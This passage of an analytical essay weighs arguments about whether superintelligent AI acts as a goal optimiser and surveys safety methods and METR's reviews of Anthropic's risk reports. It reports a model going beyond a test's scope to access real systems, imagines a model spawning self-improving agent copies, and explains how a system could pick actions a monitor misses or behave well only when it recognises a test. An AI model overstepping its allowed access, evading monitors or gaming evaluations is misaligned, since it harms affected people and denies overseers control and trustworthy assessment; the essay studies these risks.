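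Changing goals could even add to the danger. Suppose that 1% of the goals a system might adopt would lead it to cause a catastrophe. A system that picks one goal at random and keeps it has a 1% chance of having a catastrophic goal. A system that picks 50 in turn has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance, or about 40%, of having at least one. Goertzel would object that goals aren't random, because they grow out of earlier goals and experience with people. That might make later goals safer, but someone would have to explain why this growth should keep them within the range that people can live with. One of Goertzel's examples of an open-ended process is natural selection, which he calls extremely cruel and wasteful. As part of that process, mammals replaced the dinosaurs without needing to have that as a goal.

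The conclusion also depends on what people build. If reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers, the dangers Goertzel associates with them will remain, however open-ended other kinds of intelligence might be. The experiment on o3 suggests that reinforcement learning can push a model towards maximising reward.

Goertzel is more convincing about probability. He complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that a disaster is possible and then write as though it were likely. The criticism is fair, but it would apply equally if every superintelligence were an optimiser. He points out that people won't choose a mind at random, but they wouldn't choose an optimiser's goals at random either.

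### A dangerous answer from a system without goals

The online essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that a system without goals of its own isn't necessarily safe. It describes a hypothetical language model that lacks almost everything people worry about. The model doesn't want anything, remembers nothing between answers, and can think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time. It just answers questions as well as it can.

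A user asks a model how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt the model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then run the code. The user reads the program and decides not to run it.

The author then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. It might have crashed, or placed far too many orders. But one copy of the model might also have detected the poor coordination between copies and written code to improve it. Later copies could have improved on that code, until a growing network of programs was skilfully pursuing paperclips. This could happen without anyone training the model to aim for such a network, because training made it good at finding answers that work, and setting up an agent is one of them. The "tiger" in the title is this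 general skill at finding answers, which the author calls optimality, and agents are the means by which it does harm.

Banning agents may not be enough. If a user asks a model only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model might explain how to build self-replicating machines, which somebody could then use to kill everyone. Human history has similar examples. People studied biology and physics for reasons other than ending the human race, but what they learned made engineered viruses and nuclear weapons possible.

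The growth of the network is the weakest part of the story. It requires many short bursts of thought, from a model that never gets smarter, to self-organise into something formidable. Mistakes could instead build up faster than the copies corrected them, as happened when trading agents took over another agent's bad record. If the network did succeed, it would be an optimiser in the behavioural sense, so this part of the story shows how a model that isn't an optimiser could help to create one. The factory example is a better challenge to Goertzel, because people can misuse a machine whether or not it pursues anything.

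The author accepts that a system without goals has one real advantage, in that it doesn't care whether anybody carries out its plans. An agent that wanted paperclips might have tried to persuade the user to run the program. But this only helps if somebody reads the plan and can recognise the danger, and today's coding agents often run the code they write, perhaps before anybody has read it.

Some recent incidents are less extreme versions of this problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.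 In separate tests, Claude models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists a critic's complaints about Anthropic, including a letter to Congress that the company later walked back. In the letter, Anthropic attributed incidents of this kind to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". Even if the letter's distinction had been correct, it would have been little comfort, because a task that somebody had just given the models was enough to make them willing to do harm.

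### When nobody can explain the system

Goertzel bets that human concepts won't explain most of what a superintelligence does or how it works. If he is right, this would weaken Bostrom's argument that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to gather resources, because the argument relies on human ideas of goals and resources. It would equally weaken any reassurance that a superintelligence will be "cooperative" or "compassionate", since those are human ideas too.

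Goertzel comes close to accepting this in one passage. He suggests that very advanced AI systems might go somewhere people can't detect and leave us alone, but adds that "we just can't know", any more than ants can predict whether people settling a new continent will destroy the ants' colonies.

A few forecasts might still hold, since his bets are about most of a system's behaviour, not all of it. Ants have no concept of a building, but a construction site can still kill them, and they would need only a crude idea of moving earth to see the danger. Similarly, people need air, food and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, so a system that changed the planet enough could kill them whatever its reasons were. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of the system's mind, but nobody can turn it into a probability without knowing how much the system will change the planet.

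If the arguments on both sides are weak, much depends on which side has to prove its case. Goertzel favours the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which requires people to consider the harm done by restricting a technology, including lost opportunities, as well as the technology's risks. Goertzel imagines a caveman warning that farming could kill everybody. The caveman might have been right that this was possible, but humanity would have made little progress if it had listened to him.

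Farming, however, spread over thousands of years. People could see it fail in one valley and do things differently in the next, which might not be possible with a superintelligence. Goertzel also argues that advanced AI could protect people from other technologies, such as engineered diseases. If so, delaying it could lead to deaths. But people who can't explain most of the AI's behaviour have little basis for predicting that it will help.

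### Safety methods that need an objective

The answer also affects which safety methods to rely on. Some methods give the system an objective or look for one it already has, while others limit or check what it does, whatever causes it to act that way.

| Method | What it assumes about the system | If the system has no stable objective |
|---|---|---|
| Specify a goal or utility function | It will go on pursuing what its designers specify | The specification may have little effect on later behaviour |
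| Test for a particular goal, such as reward | Researchers have thought of the right goal | The test may find nothing, though the system is still harmful |
| Satisfy its cheap preferences | Its preferences last long enough to bargain with | The bargain may fail when they change |
| Restrict its access to networks and equipment | People know which kinds of access are dangerous | Still useful |
| Monitor its actions and block harmful ones | People or software can recognise harm in time | Still useful |
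| Measure what it is able to do | Tests bring out its full abilities | Still useful |

Training an AI to have a trustworthy character falls somewhere in between. It requires the character to persist in situations that the training didn't cover, but it doesn't require a single objective.

The last three methods don't assume that a system has an objective, but they may work much less well against an optimiser. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and a system attempts five. If the monitor misses actions at random, the chance that it misses all five is 1 in 100,000. But a system that selects actions to avoid detection, and can predict which ones the monitor will miss, can choose all five from those. Evidence that a system doesn't plan around obstacles should therefore increase confidence in a monitor, though less so if the system keeps repeating one mistake that the monitor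 can't detect.

Limiting a superintelligence to actions that people understand would also have a cost, like the untreated fungus in Conitzer's story about ants.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several kinds of evidence about the danger from the company's models. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. The safeguards include monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes. But Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent catastrophic harm if a model were severely and pervasively misaligned and nobody knew.

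The report distinguishes misalignment that appears only in certain contexts from pervasive misalignment. The distinction is useful to anyone who doubts that models have one overall goal, because a collection of habits could be harmless in most situations and dangerous in a few.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, assessed Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.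 After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Their main reason holds whether or not the models are optimisers. A model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whether it is maximising a goal, playing a character or following a bad habit. But the reason gets weaker as models improve, and it depends on knowing what they can do. By June, METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

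METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more private information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of that report.

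Once a model can cause a catastrophe, its developers need to know what it will do with its abilities, but good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report in March, METR (2026) was concerned that models' awareness of being tested could make the company's alignment assessment less sensitive. A model pursuing a hidden goal might behave well because it recognises the test, while one with a dangerous habit might do so because the test never includes the situation that triggers the habit. Evaluators could look for the hidden goal by making tests harder to distinguish from real use, but they would need to test a much wider range of situations to find the habit.
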